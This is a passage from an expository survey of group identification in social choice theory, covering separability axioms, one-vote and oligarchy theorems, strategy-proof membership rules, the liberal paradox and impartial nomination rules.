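Miller allows the regiment to use one rule, f, for officers and another, g, for gentlemen. But under meet separability, f(P) ∩ g(Q) and f(Q) ∩ g(P) must both equal the result for P ∧ Q. If both rules admit Tom under some profile Q, then f and g agree about him for every P. Such a Q exists if the rules are non-degenerate, meaning that each person is in under some profile and out under another. So the regiment must use the same rule for every group.

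### How the two axioms leave a single vote

Miller determines all the non-degenerate rules that satisfy each axiom. For meet separability, these are the *agreement rules*, which fix a set of table entries for each person and admit the person exactly when all of those entries are 1. Under unanimity, for example, the set is the person's whole column. The entries can also be about other people, as in the rule that admits Alice exactly when Bob and Charlie name each other.

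The entries that matter for Alice are the 1s in the smallest profile that admits her. By meet separability, if two profiles admit her, so does the profile containing only the 1s they share. Combining all the profiles that admit her in this way produces the smallest one. Meet separability also implies that adding votes never removes anyone, so a profile admits Alice exactly when it contains all the 1s of that smallest profile.

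For join separability, the same argument gives the *nomination rules* once "in" and "out" are exchanged. These also assign each person a fixed set of entries, but the person is in if at least one of those entries is 1. The inclusive rule is an example. The economics department only merges lists, so it can use any nomination rule. It could let every professor invite anyone, or let econometricians invite econometricians and political economists invite political economists.

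A rule that satisfies both axioms must be both an agreement rule and a nomination rule. Because it is a nomination rule, some entry gets Alice in even if all the others are 0. Because it is an agreement rule, every entry that counts is necessary, so no other entry can count. Her membership therefore depends on that entry alone, which makes the rule a one-vote rule. Dictatorship and self-identification are one-vote rules, as is a rule that admits Alice exactly when Bob names Charlie. Apart from self-identification, every consent rule that takes opinions into account, including majority rule, violates at least one of the axioms.

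Duality can replace either separability axiom, because a rule that satisfies duality and one of these axioms also satisfies the other. The people who are not both officers and gentlemen are those who are non-officers or non-gentlemen, so exchanging members and non-members turns "and" into "or".

With at least three people, symmetry (which Miller calls anonymity) leaves only self-identification. Suppose Alice's membership depended on an entry that involves somebody else, say Bob. If Bob and a third person exchanged names, the entry would move even though Alice kept her name. Symmetry does not allow this, so the entry must be Alice's opinion of herself.

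Miller's result has an advantage over Kasher and Rubinstein's theorem, because neither separability axiom mentions self-opinions or requires a person's status to depend only on opinions about that person. But as Cho and Ju point out in *Multinary group identification*, the model makes the strong assumption that the list of people who are both officers and gentlemen can depend only on opinions about who is both. The regiment could instead take majority votes on the two questions separately and list everyone who wins both. The two methods would then agree by definition, but the regiment would have to accept that Tom is on the list although only one judge in three thinks he should be. It would also have to choose which questions to treat as basic, because Tom would not be on the list if the regiment voted on "officer" and "both" instead.

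### Three or more named groups

Miller's groups can overlap. Cho and Ju study the case where each person must belong to exactly one of at least three named groups, such as J, K and L. Each entry P(i, j) is now the name of the group in which i places j, and a rule assigns each person to one group.

Their main axiom is *independence of irrelevant opinions*. Whether someone is a J may depend on who counts whom as a J, but not on whether people place the others in K or L. A rule that places each person in the group with the most votes violates this. Suppose three of seven people place Alice in J and four place her in K, so she is a K. If two of the four move her to L, J has the most votes and she becomes a J, although nobody has changed their mind about whether she is a J.

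Cho and Ju think the axiom suits ethnic groups, which have no order from lower to higher, but they do not recommend it for all groups. If a club has non-members, regular members and honorary members, for example, somebody who counts Alice as an honorary member surely supports her claim to be at least a regular one.

They prove that only one-vote rules, in which a fixed entry of the table determines the person's group, satisfy this axiom and non-degeneracy. The argument for a given person, Alice, has three steps.

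1. Alice never joins a group that nobody mentions. Suppose some profile places her in J. Replace every entry other than J with K. Opinions about who is a J stay the same, so Alice is still in J and not in L, which no longer appears in the table. By independence, she is never in L when nobody mentions it. The same reasoning works for every group except J itself. By non-degeneracy, some profile places Alice in a different group, and starting from that profile covers J too.
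2. The name of the group makes no difference. Suppose a set S of entries names J and all the other entries name L. By step 1, Alice is in J or L. If the entries in S change to K, opinions about L stay the same, so Alice is in L exactly if she was before. S therefore gets her into K exactly when it gets her into J. Call S *winning* if it gets her into whichever group it names.
3. However we divide the table among three groups, exactly one part wins, because Alice belongs to exactly one group. Now split a winning part in two and let the halves name different groups. The rest of the table still loses, so exactly one half wins. If we keep splitting, we reach a single winning entry. Alice always belongs to the group that this entry names, since otherwise two separate parts of the table would win.

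As in Miller's model, symmetry then leaves self-identification as the only rule if there are at least three people. With two people, it allows four rules, including one under which each person decides about the other.

Step 3 needs the third group because the votes in the two halves and in the rest of the table must be for different groups. With only two groups, the independence axiom has no effect, so majority rule and the other consent rules satisfy it. Non-degeneracy excludes only rules that fix somebody's group in advance. Without it, some "legacy members" may have a fixed group, but a single vote still decides the group of each other person.

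### Belonging to no group, or to several

Cho and Ju stress the importance of the requirement that everyone belong to exactly one group. If a person may belong to none, a society can place Alice in J when a majority counts her as a J, and similarly for K and L, and leave her without a group when there is no majority. Since each judge names only one group for her, two groups cannot both get a majority. This rule satisfies independence of irrelevant opinions and has no single decisive vote. The proof fails at step 3, since there may now be no winning part of the table.

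Independence alone no longer guarantees sensible results. Cho and Ju give the example of a rule that places a person in the group they claim only if that person places nobody else in it. Alice, who calls herself a J, loses her place in the group if she also recognises Bob as a J.

If people may belong to several groups, a society can apply a separate consent rule to each group. Suppose a society of five admits each person to the group they claim, and to any other group unless at least three people, including that person, reject the membership. If Alice calls herself a J and three others call her a K, she belongs to both groups. The theorem also fails if judges may leave entries blank, as they would have to in any large society, since nobody has an opinion about millions of strangers.

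Another way to relax the axiom is to start from people's existing groups. Under Cho and Ju's *regrouping consent rules*, people can always stay where they are, but need a certain number of supporters to move. Whether Alice moves to K depends only on opinions about who is a K. Whether she stays in her current group, J, can depend on opinions about K and L, because she needs enough support to leave. So the axiom holds for every group except the one she starts in. For example, a society that keeps a register of religions could adopt such a rule without deciding how people came to be on the register.

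### What a census assumes

Censuses usually rely on self-identification for ethnicity. Cho and Ju mention the 2011 British census, which had 18 ethnic categories, and quote a 2003 guide from the UK's Office for National Statistics. According to the guide, belonging to an ethnic group is "subjectively meaningful to the person concerned". The office therefore could not determine ethnicity from objective information, as it could with age, and asked people which group they saw themselves as belonging to.

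Cho and Ju reply that subjectivity is why one might ask for everybody's opinion about everybody. The lack of an objective fact, they argue, doesn't imply that a person's own opinion should prevail over the opinions of others. They offer their theorem as the justification for letting it prevail. But some of the 18 categories are combinations, such as "White and Asian". Somebody who counts Alice as Asian is closer to placing her in that category than somebody who counts her as Irish, so the categories are related in the way that Cho and Ju say makes their axiom inappropriate.

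The office can also argue more simply that a census of how people see themselves measures self-descriptions, so it does not have to combine opinions at all. This defence does not cover uses of the data that treat the answers as more than self-descriptions.

Craven (2022), in *Self-designation and group allocation*, approaches censuses from the side of their critics. He extends Kasher and Rubinstein's theorem to several named groups, using weaker conditions than most other extensions, and concludes that anyone who thinks a self-reported census gives a false picture must reject at least one of them. He uses five:

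- *Unanimity*: people belong to a group if everyone places them there, and do not belong to it if nobody does.
- *Weak independence*: a person's group changes only if somebody changes their opinion of that person or if somebody else's group changes too.
- *Weak monotonicity*: extra support for the group a person is already in does not remove them from it. The condition applies only when opinions about everyone else are unanimous.
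- *Non-discrimination*: if two people each claim J and everyone else places both of them in K, they end up in the same group.
- *Accountability*: if somebody claims J but ends up elsewhere, J has at least one other member.

The proof starts from a case in which Alice claims J but ends up in K. Everyone then changes their opinions of the people other than Alice, so that each of those people is unanimously placed in the group they are already in. By unanimity they stay there, and by weak independence so does Alice. Next, everyone except Alice places her in K, and by weak monotonicity she remains there. By accountability, J must have other members. Finally, each of these members still claims J while everyone else places them in K, just as with Alice. Nobody else can be in J, because nobody places anyone else there. Accountability and non-discrimination then put Alice and all the other claimants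 in J. But opinions of Alice have not changed in this last step, and neither has anyone else's group, so by weak independence she should still be in K.

Craven regards accountability as the most vulnerable condition. If students grade each other's contributions to a project and one of them claims a distinction, accountability implies that somebody must get one. A tutor would reasonably refuse to award one on that basis, and can instead place each student in the category with the most support. This rule violates accountability but satisfies the other four conditions if it breaks ties suitably.

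Critics of a census can refuse too. They only have to say that a category could be empty even though somebody claims it. They can say this and still think that every category in the actual census has many true members. They can also reject the framework. As Craven notes, critics who think that having a Jewish mother makes someone a Jew rely on information beyond people's opinions, and Craven's conditions assume there is none.

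Craven misreads Cho and Ju's independence axiom as a stronger version of his own, under which a person's group depends only on opinions about that person. Cho and Ju's axiom allows a rule that puts Alice in whichever group Bob places Charlie. That rule violates Craven's weak independence, because Bob can move Alice alone by changing his opinion of Charlie, so neither result is a special case of the other.

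### When no named group may be empty

Cho and Ju allow empty groups, as does Craven. Kasher and Rubinstein's dictatorship theorem instead requires both groups, the members and the non-members, to contain at least one person. Maniquet and Mongin extend the theorem to three or more groups. Each judge places at least one person in every group, and the rule must do the same. If the rule also follows unanimous opinions and satisfies independence, meaning that a person's group depends only on opinions about that person, it is a dictatorship.

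Self-identification fails because it leaves K and L empty when all the judges place themselves in J, even if they place other people in K and L.

Maniquet and Mongin first show that people can only end up in a group where at least one judge has placed them. Suppose a coalition gets Alice into J when everyone else places her in K. If the coalition now places Bob in K, the others place him in L, and nobody places any third person in K, then Bob is the only person left who can fill K, because Alice is in J. So the coalition gets Bob into K against everyone else. Repeating this extends the coalition's power to every person and every group. Coalitions with this power can then shrink to a single judge, as in the two-group theorem.

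Maniquet and Mongin first derived the result from a theorem by Dokow and Holzman on questions with more than two answers, as they explain in *Judgment Aggregation Theory Can Entail New Social Choice Results*. That version did not cover the case of three people and three groups. Dokow and Holzman had applied the theorem to the opposite requirement, that no group have more than one member, as when a committee assigns people to jobs. That requirement also leads to dictatorship.

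*Classification Aggregation without Unanimity* replaces unanimity with the weaker condition that each person can end up in any group. It shows that if there are more people than groups, one judge still decides everything, except that the rule may relabel the groups, so that everyone the judge calls a J becomes a K. Filmus drops this weaker condition too, and finds that the only additional rules are those that fix at least one person in each group in advance.

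Degrees of membership avoid this problem, as they did for one group. If every judge places at least one person wholly in each group, each judge's degrees for a group add up to at least 1, and so do the degrees averaged across judges. *Fuzzy Classification Aggregation* (2024) shows that weighted averages are the only non-dictatorial rules that satisfy independence, a weak form of unanimity and a condition called optimality.

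### Groups without names

People may agree that a society consists of several communities but disagree about their names or number. Kasher and Rubinstein's third theorem covers this case. Each judge divides the society into any number of unnamed groups, and the rule must produce a single division, or *partition*. In Kasher and Rubinstein's example, some judges think two people are both Js and others think both are fake Js, but all of them place the two in the same group.

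Such a partition amounts to an answer, for every pair of people, to the question of whether they belong together. The answers must be *transitive*, which means that if 1 belongs with 2, and 2 with 3, then 1 belongs with 3. Majority voting on pairs can violate this:

| | 1 with 2? | 2 with 3? | 1 with 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1: {1, 2, 3} | yes | yes | yes |
| Person 2: {1, 2}, {3} | yes | no | no |
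| Person 3: {1}, {2, 3} | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Kasher and Rubinstein consider two axioms. Consensus requires that two people belong together if every judge says so. Independence requires that whether two people belong together depends only on the judges' opinions about that pair. They prove that only oligarchies satisfy both axioms. In an oligarchy, two people belong together exactly when all the members of some fixed set of judges, the oligarchs, agree that they do.

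This is not quite right as stated, because the rule that always puts everyone in one group also satisfies both axioms. Kasher and Rubinstein say that this rule violates consensus, but their consensus axiom applies only to pairs whom everyone puts together. *Separability and Aggregation of Equivalence Relations* (Dimitrov, Marchant and Mishra, 2010) sets out the axioms that Fishburn and Rubinstein used for the same theorem in 1986. Those axioms also require that a pair whom everyone separates stay apart, which excludes the rule.

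The proof is short for a society of at least three people. A set of judges is winning for a pair if the two belong together when exactly those judges say they do.

1. A set that wins for 1 and 2 also wins for 1 and 3. Let every judge put 2 and 3 together, and let only the judges in the set add 1 to them. Then 1 belongs with 2, and 2 with 3, so 1 belongs with 3, although only the judges in the set put them together. In this way the set wins for every pair.
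2. If two sets win, so does their overlap. Let the judges in one set put 1 with 2, and those in the other put 2 with 3. Only judges in both sets then put 1 with 3, but by transitivity 1 belongs with 3.
3. A set still wins when it gains judges. Let the judges in a winning set put all three together, and let the additional judges put only 1 with 3. By transitivity 1 again belongs with 3, and exactly the judges in the enlarged set say so.

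The overlap of all the winning sets is therefore also a winning set, and its members are the oligarchs. If the overlap is empty, everyone is always put in the same group.

An oligarchy lets each oligarch split any group, so one who places everybody alone breaks up every community. To avoid this, one could join any two people whom a majority puts together, and also any two connected by a chain of such pairs. In the table's example, this puts all three people together. But if persons 2 and 3 switch to placing everybody alone, majorities keep all three apart. The method then separates 1 from 3 although nobody has changed their opinion about that pair, so it violates independence.

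Consensus also adds little here. Filmus shows that a rule required only to satisfy independence starts from a fixed partition and never joins people from different parts of it. Each part with at least three people has its own set of oligarchs, and if that set is empty, the part always stays together. Any method can decide whether a two-person part stays together. Filmus also shows that if judges draw their partitions at random and a rule seldom violates transitivity, the rule must be close to an oligarchy unless it almost always separates some pair.

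### Infinitely many judges

Fioravanti and Tohmé ask which of Kasher and Rubinstein's theorems hold when a society has infinitely many people. They have in mind groups that change without a definite end, such as the citizens of Germany before and after reunification, if we count the same citizen in 1985 and in 2018 as two different judges.

They conclude that self-identification is still the only rule that satisfies symmetry, weak independence and the liberal principle, but these three axioms no longer rule out every alternative. Another rule that satisfies all three follows people's claims when only finitely many people claim membership or only finitely many deny it, and otherwise admits exactly those who deny it. It satisfies weak independence because one person's status cannot make the difference between the two cases. But if everyone lists the even-numbered people, the rule selects the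 odd-numbered ones.

This rule violates consensus. In a finite society, consensus follows from the three axioms by induction on the length of a list, but the induction does not cover lists that are infinite and leave out infinitely many people. With consensus as a fourth axiom, the rest of Sung and Dimitrov's proof works for a society of any size.

Fioravanti and Tohmé rightly conclude that rules for combining partitions need not be oligarchies when there are infinitely many judges, although their example can violate transitivity. One rule that works puts two people together when all but finitely many judges do. If finitely many judges separate 1 from 2, and finitely many separate 2 from 3, then only finitely many can separate 1 from 3. No finite set of judges has any influence, so there are no oligarchs.

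Fioravanti and Tohmé also claim that the only new rules are "anti-oligarchies", which put two people together when all the judges who separate them belong to some fixed set. But an anti-oligarchy is just the oligarchy of everyone outside that set, and their claim leaves out the rule just described. That rule has no practical use, because only finitely many people will have given their opinion by any date.

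### Why similar axioms lead to self-rule or oligarchy

*Rules for Aggregating Information* (Chambers and Miller, 2010) applies meet separability to partitions. Together with two mild conditions, it leads to oligarchies there, whereas in Miller's model it leads to agreement rules. Both kinds of rule require every relevant vote to be favourable, but an agreement rule can use different votes for different people, while an oligarchy uses the same judges for every pair.

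Transitivity makes this necessary. Suppose Alice alone decided whether 1 belongs with 2, and Bob alone decided whether 2 belongs with 3. If both said yes, 1 would have to belong with 3, even if no judge had put 1 and 3 together. The answer for 1 and 3 would depend on opinions about other pairs.

For the same reason, self-identification has no counterpart for partitions. The natural candidate, which puts two people together exactly when both agree that they belong together, does not always produce a partition. If person 1 chooses {1, 2}, {3}, person 2 chooses {1, 2, 3} and person 3 chooses {1}, {2, 3}, the rule puts 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, but not 1 with 3, because both deny that they belong together.

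In Cho and Ju's model, somebody who is a J cannot also be a K, but how one person is classified doesn't restrict how anyone else is classified. So a different person can decide each classification, and under symmetry each person decides their own.

Partitions and named groups also differ in whether there is a neutral default when judges disagree. A partition can separate every pair of people on whom the oligarchs disagree, so several judges can share power as oligarchs, each with a veto over putting two people together. When everyone must belong to exactly one named group, making any group the default for everybody would favour that group, so power cannot be shared in this way.

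| What the rule must produce | Independence applies to | Answers that constrain each other | Safe default | Remaining rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of three or more named groups for each person | each group | those about the same person | none | one vote per person |
| At most one named group for each person | each group | those about the same person | no group | many, including consent rules |
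| Three or more named groups, none empty | each person | those about different people | none | dictatorships |
| A partition into unnamed groups | each pair | those about different pairs | apart | oligarchies |

The table assumes that the rule follows unanimous opinions, which also excludes the rule that always puts everyone together.

An oligarchy can be the best rule when a partition represents what people know. In Chambers and Miller's model, a judge groups together possible states of the world that the judge cannot tell apart. One judge might know whether the sun is shining, and another whether it is freezing. If they pool what they know, they can distinguish all four combinations, and only states that neither can tell apart stay together. Pooling is the oligarchy that includes every judge, and the only oligarchy that treats all judges alike. The same rule makes sense for communities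 if judges separate two people only when they have proof of a difference, but it is much harder to defend if one judge's dislike is enough to split a community.

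## Preferences over who belongs: honesty, efficiency and personal rights

Most of the results so far take people's lists as given. But people often care about the outcome, and under some rules, such as the distance-based rule, they can get an outcome they prefer by submitting a false list. To find out which rules prevent this, we need to know what people want as well as what they report.

### When honest reporting is best

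Suppose each person ranks all the possible groups (a society of ten has 1,024). A ranking is *separable* if, for each person, adding them to a group either always makes it better or always makes it worse, whoever else belongs. The favourite group of someone with separable preferences consists of everyone whose membership they welcome, and an honest list names exactly these people.

When preferences are separable, honesty is a *dominant strategy* under any rule that satisfies independence and monotonicity, meaning that no other list gives a person a better result, whatever the others report. By independence, a person's entry about j can affect only j's status, and by monotonicity, any effect is in the direction of the entry. So if a false list changes the result, every change either admits someone the person wants out or excludes someone they want in. By separability, each of these changes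 makes the group worse for that person.

Without separability, the argument fails. Suppose three people use majority rule, and person 3 wants a married couple, 1 and 2, to join together or not at all. Person 1 names only themselves and person 2 names nobody. If 3 honestly names both, 1 gets in without 2, which is the result 3 wanted to avoid. If 3 names nobody, both stay out, which 3 prefers.

Under self-identification, as Samet and Schmeidler point out, a person's list determines only their own status. The rule therefore needs a weaker assumption, that each person's wish to be in or out does not depend on who else belongs.

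Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, proved a converse for voters who choose a subset of some objects. Under *voting by committees*, each object has its own winning coalitions, as each candidate does under a monotonic and independent membership rule. When preferences are separable, voting by committees rules are the only ones that nobody can manipulate and that can produce every subset. Group identification is the special case in which the objects are the voters themselves, and consent rules are examples of voting by committees.

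### Strategy-proof membership rules

Ten people can form 1,024 possible groups, too many for anyone to be expected to rank. Cho and Saporiti (2015), in *Incentives, Fairness, and Efficiency in Group Identification*, use only the part of the ranking that can be inferred from a person's list of who belongs, if preferences are separable. A person ranks group G above group H if H differs from their list on everyone G differs on, and on at least one other person. In a society of two, someone who lists only person 2 ranks {2} first and {1} last. We can't infer how they compare the empty group with {1, 2}, because these differ from the list on different people.

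Cho and Saporiti call a rule *strategy-proof* if a false list always leads either to the group the honest list would give or to a lower-ranked one. The two groups must be comparable using the honest list alone, so no one with separable preferences can gain by lying, however they fill in the rest of their ranking.

They prove that a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it satisfies independence and monotonicity, that is, when it is voting by committees. We have already seen one direction. For the other, suppose that person i changes only their opinion of j, and the group changes from G to H. Strategy-proofness requires someone with the old list to rank G above H, and someone with the new list to rank H above G. If G and H differed about a third person k, G would have to match the old list on k and H would have to match the new one. Both lists contain the same opinion of k, so G and H can differ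 only about j, whose status has moved in the same direction as i's opinion. Changing one entry at a time extends this to any two profiles.

This excludes the recursive rules and any of Miller's one-vote rules that decide a person's membership by an opinion about somebody else. If Alice belongs exactly when Bob names Charlie, and Bob wants only one of them in the group, he has to lie about Charlie to get the result he wants for Alice.

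The theorem also holds when people may submit only certain lists, provided that one can get from any permitted list to any other by changing one opinion at a time, each at most once. With three or more people, the lists that name some but not all of them meet this condition. If the group must also include some people but not everyone, the dictatorship theorem applies, so a strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship or fix somebody's status in advance. Barbera, Masso and Neme (2000), in *Voting by Committees Under Constraints*, study limits on which sets can be chosen more generally. They find that strategy-proof rules still take the form of voting by committees, but the committees for different objects must fit together in ways that depend on which sets are feasible.

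### Equal treatment and efficiency

Cho and Saporiti add two requirements. *Equal treatment of equals* says that if two people hold the same opinions about everybody, and each person has the same opinion of both, then both must be in or both out. For voting by committees, this means that if a coalition wins for i but not for j, it must contain exactly one of them. If it contained both or neither, its members could name both i and j while everyone else named neither. The two would then be equals, but only i would get in.

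Suppose that in a society of three, persons 1 and 2 together can admit either of themselves, but 3 needs everyone's vote. This rule treats equals equally. It stops doing so if the coalition that can admit 1 or 2 is changed from {1, 2} to {1, 3}, while 3 still needs everyone's vote. If 1 and 3 both vote for {1, 3} and 2 votes for nobody, then 1 is admitted and 3 is not, even though they cast and receive the same votes.

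The requirement is so weak that dictatorships satisfy it, because the dictator votes for an equal exactly when the dictator votes for themselves. Oligarchies, consent rules and any rule that uses the same committee for every candidate also satisfy it. Cho and Saporiti think this wider family is useful when some people's opinions deserve more weight, for instance because of their expertise. Kasher and Rubinstein's pairwise symmetry, which also covers two people who each name only themselves, excludes dictators. Full symmetry leaves only the consent rules.

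A group is *efficient* in Cho and Saporiti's sense if there is no other group that everybody prefers to it. This is equivalent to consensus, which requires that people named by everybody are in and people named by nobody are out. The two are equivalent because changing the status of a person about whom opinions are divided always goes against somebody's list. A strategy-proof rule is efficient as long as nobody's status is fixed in advance, because if j gets in under at least one profile, then by monotonicity j also gets in when everybody names j.

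Efficiency is a weak requirement here because lists reveal so little about preferences. If person 1 names only 1 and person 2 names only 2, the empty group counts as efficient, even though both would prefer {1, 2} if they care more about getting in than about keeping the other out. With complete rankings, efficiency is far more demanding. Ju (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Voting Rules for Separable Weak Orderings*, reports that Barberà and colleagues showed that only the dictatorships among their rules are efficient when there are at least three objects. Ju lets people be indifferent about some objects and obtains serial dictatorships, under which a second person decides where the first has no preference, and so on.

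### The two readers

Self-identification can also lead to a result that everyone wants to change. In Samet and Schmeidler's example, two people have to settle who reads a salacious book. Person 1 cares most about Person 2's education and wants 2 to read it. Person 2 cares most about Person 1's morals and wants 1 not to read it. Person 1 also wants to read the book and Person 2 also wants not to, but each cares less about their own reading than about the other's.

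| | Person 1's ranking | Person 2's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | both read it | nobody reads it |
| Second | only 2 reads it | only 2 reads it |
| Third | only 1 reads it | only 1 reads it |
| Worst | nobody reads it | both read it |

If each decides for themselves, person 1 reads the book and person 2 does not, though both would prefer that 2 read it and 1 did not. Their preferences are separable, so neither can do better by lying. They could agree on the outcome they both prefer, but each would then gain by breaking the agreement, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

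This is a version of the *liberal paradox*, which the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Working in Arrow's framework, Sen required at least two people each to be decisive over one pair of alternatives, and showed that this conflicts with respect for unanimous preferences. In his example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Lewd and Prude. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd decides between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads", so "Lewd reads" ranks higher. Prude decides between "Prude reads" and "nobody reads", so "nobody reads" ranks higher. But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the social ranking is a cycle.

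In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard found that a stronger form of liberalism cannot be satisfied, even if unanimity is not required. This form rules out any outcome that a person would like to change by altering only something that is their own business. Suppose person 1 wants to belong exactly when person 2 does, and person 2 wants to belong exactly when person 1 does not. In each of the four possible groups, one of them wants to switch. The problem disappears if people's wishes about themselves do not depend on what others do. Self-identification then satisfies Gibbard's condition, but the example of the two readers shows that it can still be inefficient.

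Samet and Schmeidler define liberalism differently, as a person's power to settle their own status, whatever anyone prefers. Self-identification grants this power. Whether its results are efficient depends on how much people care about each other's status. Samet and Schmeidler call a person's preferences *moderately nosy* if the person puts their own status first and considers other people's status only when comparing outcomes that leave their own the same. If everyone is moderately nosy, self-identification is efficient, because any other group would give at least one person a status they did not choose, and that person would prefer the original result.

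This is a strong assumption. It fails for someone who would rather leave a church than see it admit a heretic, and for anyone who wants the group to match their own list on as many people as possible. Suppose three people of the second kind each name only themselves. Self-identification admits all three, so each considers the result right about one person and wrong about two. They would all prefer an empty group, which each considers right about two people.

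A rule that requires claimants to have some consent from others can still be inefficient unless the quota is high. Suppose a claimant needs s votes, including their own, in a society of n people. If everybody names exactly s people, including themselves, and is named by exactly s, everybody gets in. Each person then considers the group right about s people, and would consider the empty group right about n − s. So if s is less than half of n, everybody prefers the empty group. In *Rights and Consent*, Ju proves that when people rank groups by this count, efficiency, independence and symmetry allow only rights that need the agreement of about half the society. An efficient rule of this kind is therefore close to majority rule.

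### Rights and unanimous judgements

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, show that the conflict arises even without rankings, whenever a group assigns rights over connected propositions. In their example, Lewd and Prude each have a copy of the book, and the propositions are "Lewd reads it", "Prude reads it" and "if Lewd reads it, so does Prude". Lewd accepts all three. Prude rejects the first two but accepts the third, because he would want to know what Lewd was exposed to. If each decides about his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, which contradicts the conditional that both accept.

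Dietrich and List ask for a rule that always gives consistent results and satisfies universal domain, consensus (which they call the unanimity principle) and *minimal rights*. Minimal rights requires that at least two people are each decisive on at least one proposition and its negation.

Whether such a rule exists depends on the agenda. Two propositions p and q are *conditionally dependent* if some set of propositions in the agenda is consistent with p or its negation, and with q or its negation, but not with the chosen two together. The agenda is *connected* if any two of its propositions are conditionally dependent. Dietrich and List prove that the conditions are incompatible exactly when the agenda is connected. Unlike the dictatorship theorem, their result does not assume independence.

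To see why, suppose that person 1 has a right over p and person 2 over q, and that p, q and Y cannot all be true. Let 1 accept p and everything in Y, let 2 accept q and everything in Y, and let everyone else agree with one of them. Each person's judgements are consistent, but the group must accept p and q because of the rights, and Y because everyone accepts it, so its judgements are inconsistent. The same argument works if two separate subgroups hold the rights. Sen's theorem follows, because the agenda of propositions "x is better than y" is connected.

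Experts may also hold these rights. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, half of a committee decides whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half decides whether exceeding it would cause global warming. Each half says yes to its own question and no to the other's. The committee therefore accepts both premises, although every member rejects the conclusion that warming will occur.

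Rights over one's own membership are safe if nothing connects the propositions "1 is a member", "2 is a member" and so on, as in the plain model. Self-identification then respects both rights and unanimity. (The two readers still prefer another result, but that is a conflict over rankings, which this agenda does not contain.)

Any limit that connects two people's status puts their rights to decide about themselves at risk. Suppose a group of three must leave somebody out, and persons 1 and 2 have the right to decide about themselves. Person 1 names {1, 3}, person 2 names {2, 3} and person 3 names {1, 3}. The rights admit 1 and 2, and unanimity admits 3 because everyone names 3, so the group includes all three and breaks the limit. We saw earlier that such a limit rules out self-identification for all three people, and this example shows that even two of them cannot keep the right.

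A shared criterion can also link people's memberships. In a group defined by maternal descent, two sisters with the same mother must have the same status. If one says that both belong and the other says that neither does, letting each decide for herself admits the first and excludes the second, although both agree that their status must be the same.

Dietrich and List show that rights are compatible with unanimity in every profile exactly when no proposition in one person's sphere is conditionally dependent on one in another's. They consider this condition rare in practice. When it fails, one suitable person can still prevent the conflict in a given profile. If one person's judgement set is consistent and includes everyone else's judgements about their own affairs, it contains everything that rights and unanimity require. For membership, this is a person whose list matches what everyone says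 about themselves. Self-identification then selects that list, so the result meets any limit that the list meets. Someone who leaves other people's affairs entirely open can also prevent the conflict, but the table of 0s and 1s rules this out because it requires everyone to judge everyone.

If nobody is that tolerant, the society must weaken either rights or unanimity. Dietrich and List regard the choice as a question of values when the rights protect liberty. For expert rights, the choice also depends on which method is more accurate.

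### When everyone wants to be in

A strategy-proof rule gives people no reason to misstate what they want, but what they want may differ from what they believe. If membership brings a tax exemption, everyone may claim to belong, including those who know they do not qualify. Self-identification then admits everyone, and under a consent rule only the quota for claimants matters. Because people claim membership whether or not they belong, their claims about themselves are no evidence, and the society loses nothing by ignoring them and letting the others decide.

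Such a rule works well if there is no limit on the number of members. By independence, a person's opinions of others don't affect their own status, so someone who cares only about getting in gains nothing by misreporting them. With a fixed number of places, candidates compete, and helping a rival can hurt their own chances. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023) gives the example of peer review, where authors whose papers are close to acceptance may benefit from rating others too low. Candidates may also compete to avoid selection. In classical Athens, citizens voted on whom to expel, and *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) suggests that someone who feared expulsion might have voted for another likely target.

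Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, study a society that must choose exactly one winner. Each person nominates somebody else and cares only about whether they win themselves. A rule is *impartial* if a person's nomination never affects whether that person wins. Giving the prize to whoever has the most nominations is not impartial. Suppose everyone has received one nomination and the tie-break favours Alice. If she switches her nomination to a different person, that person has two nominations and wins instead of her.

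One impartial rule is majority with a default. It ignores the vote of one fixed person, the default winner, and gives the prize to anyone else who has a majority of the remaining votes. If nobody does, the default person wins. With nine people, a challenger needs five of the eight votes that count. Voters cannot change whether they win, because they cannot affect their own total, and if they already have a majority, their vote cannot give someone else one. However, the default person can win with no votes and has no influence on the result.

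Holzman and Moulin's *partition methods* spread power more evenly. They divide the society into districts, such as fields of research. A local winner is someone supported by a majority of their district. If there are several local winners, the one with the most votes from people who are not local winners gets the prize. A local winner's own vote affects neither their victory in the district nor the final count. If no district has a winner, which should seldom happen when there are many districts, the prize goes to a default person, whose vote does not count in the first round.

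### What impartiality rules out

Two theorems show that some such defect is unavoidable. According to the first, if an impartial rule depends only on the number of votes each person has, the same person always wins. Impartiality means that a person cannot affect whether they win by moving their vote between two others. Since all votes count alike, nobody else can affect it by moving a vote between those two either, so whether a person wins depends only on their own total. Suppose Alice wins when everyone has one vote. She then wins whenever she has one vote. If Bob won with some other total, both would have to win in a profile where he had that total and Alice had one vote, but the rule picks only one winner.

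By the second theorem, no impartial rule can both always give the prize to a person whom everyone else nominates and never give it to a person whom nobody nominates. With three people, even the first requirement is impossible. Suppose Alice nominates Bob, Bob nominates Carol, Carol nominates Alice, and Alice wins. If Alice nominates Carol instead, Carol has the votes of both others and should win, but by impartiality Alice still does. With four or more people, majority with a default meets the first requirement but violates the second. Holzman and Moulin prove the general result by averaging a rule over all ways of renaming the people. If the rule never gives the prize to a person without votes, the averaged rule gives it to a unanimous favourite with probability (n − 1)/n, but the first requirement calls for probability 1.

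Noga Alon, Felix Fischer, Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz had reached a similar result in 2011 for voters who may nominate any number of others, or nobody. They showed that an impartial rule that selects a fixed number of winners without using chance cannot guarantee any positive share of the highest possible vote total. Holzman and Moulin give the argument for one winner. Suppose nobody nominates anyone and Alice wins. If she now nominates Bob, an impartial rule must still select her, even though he has one vote and she has none.

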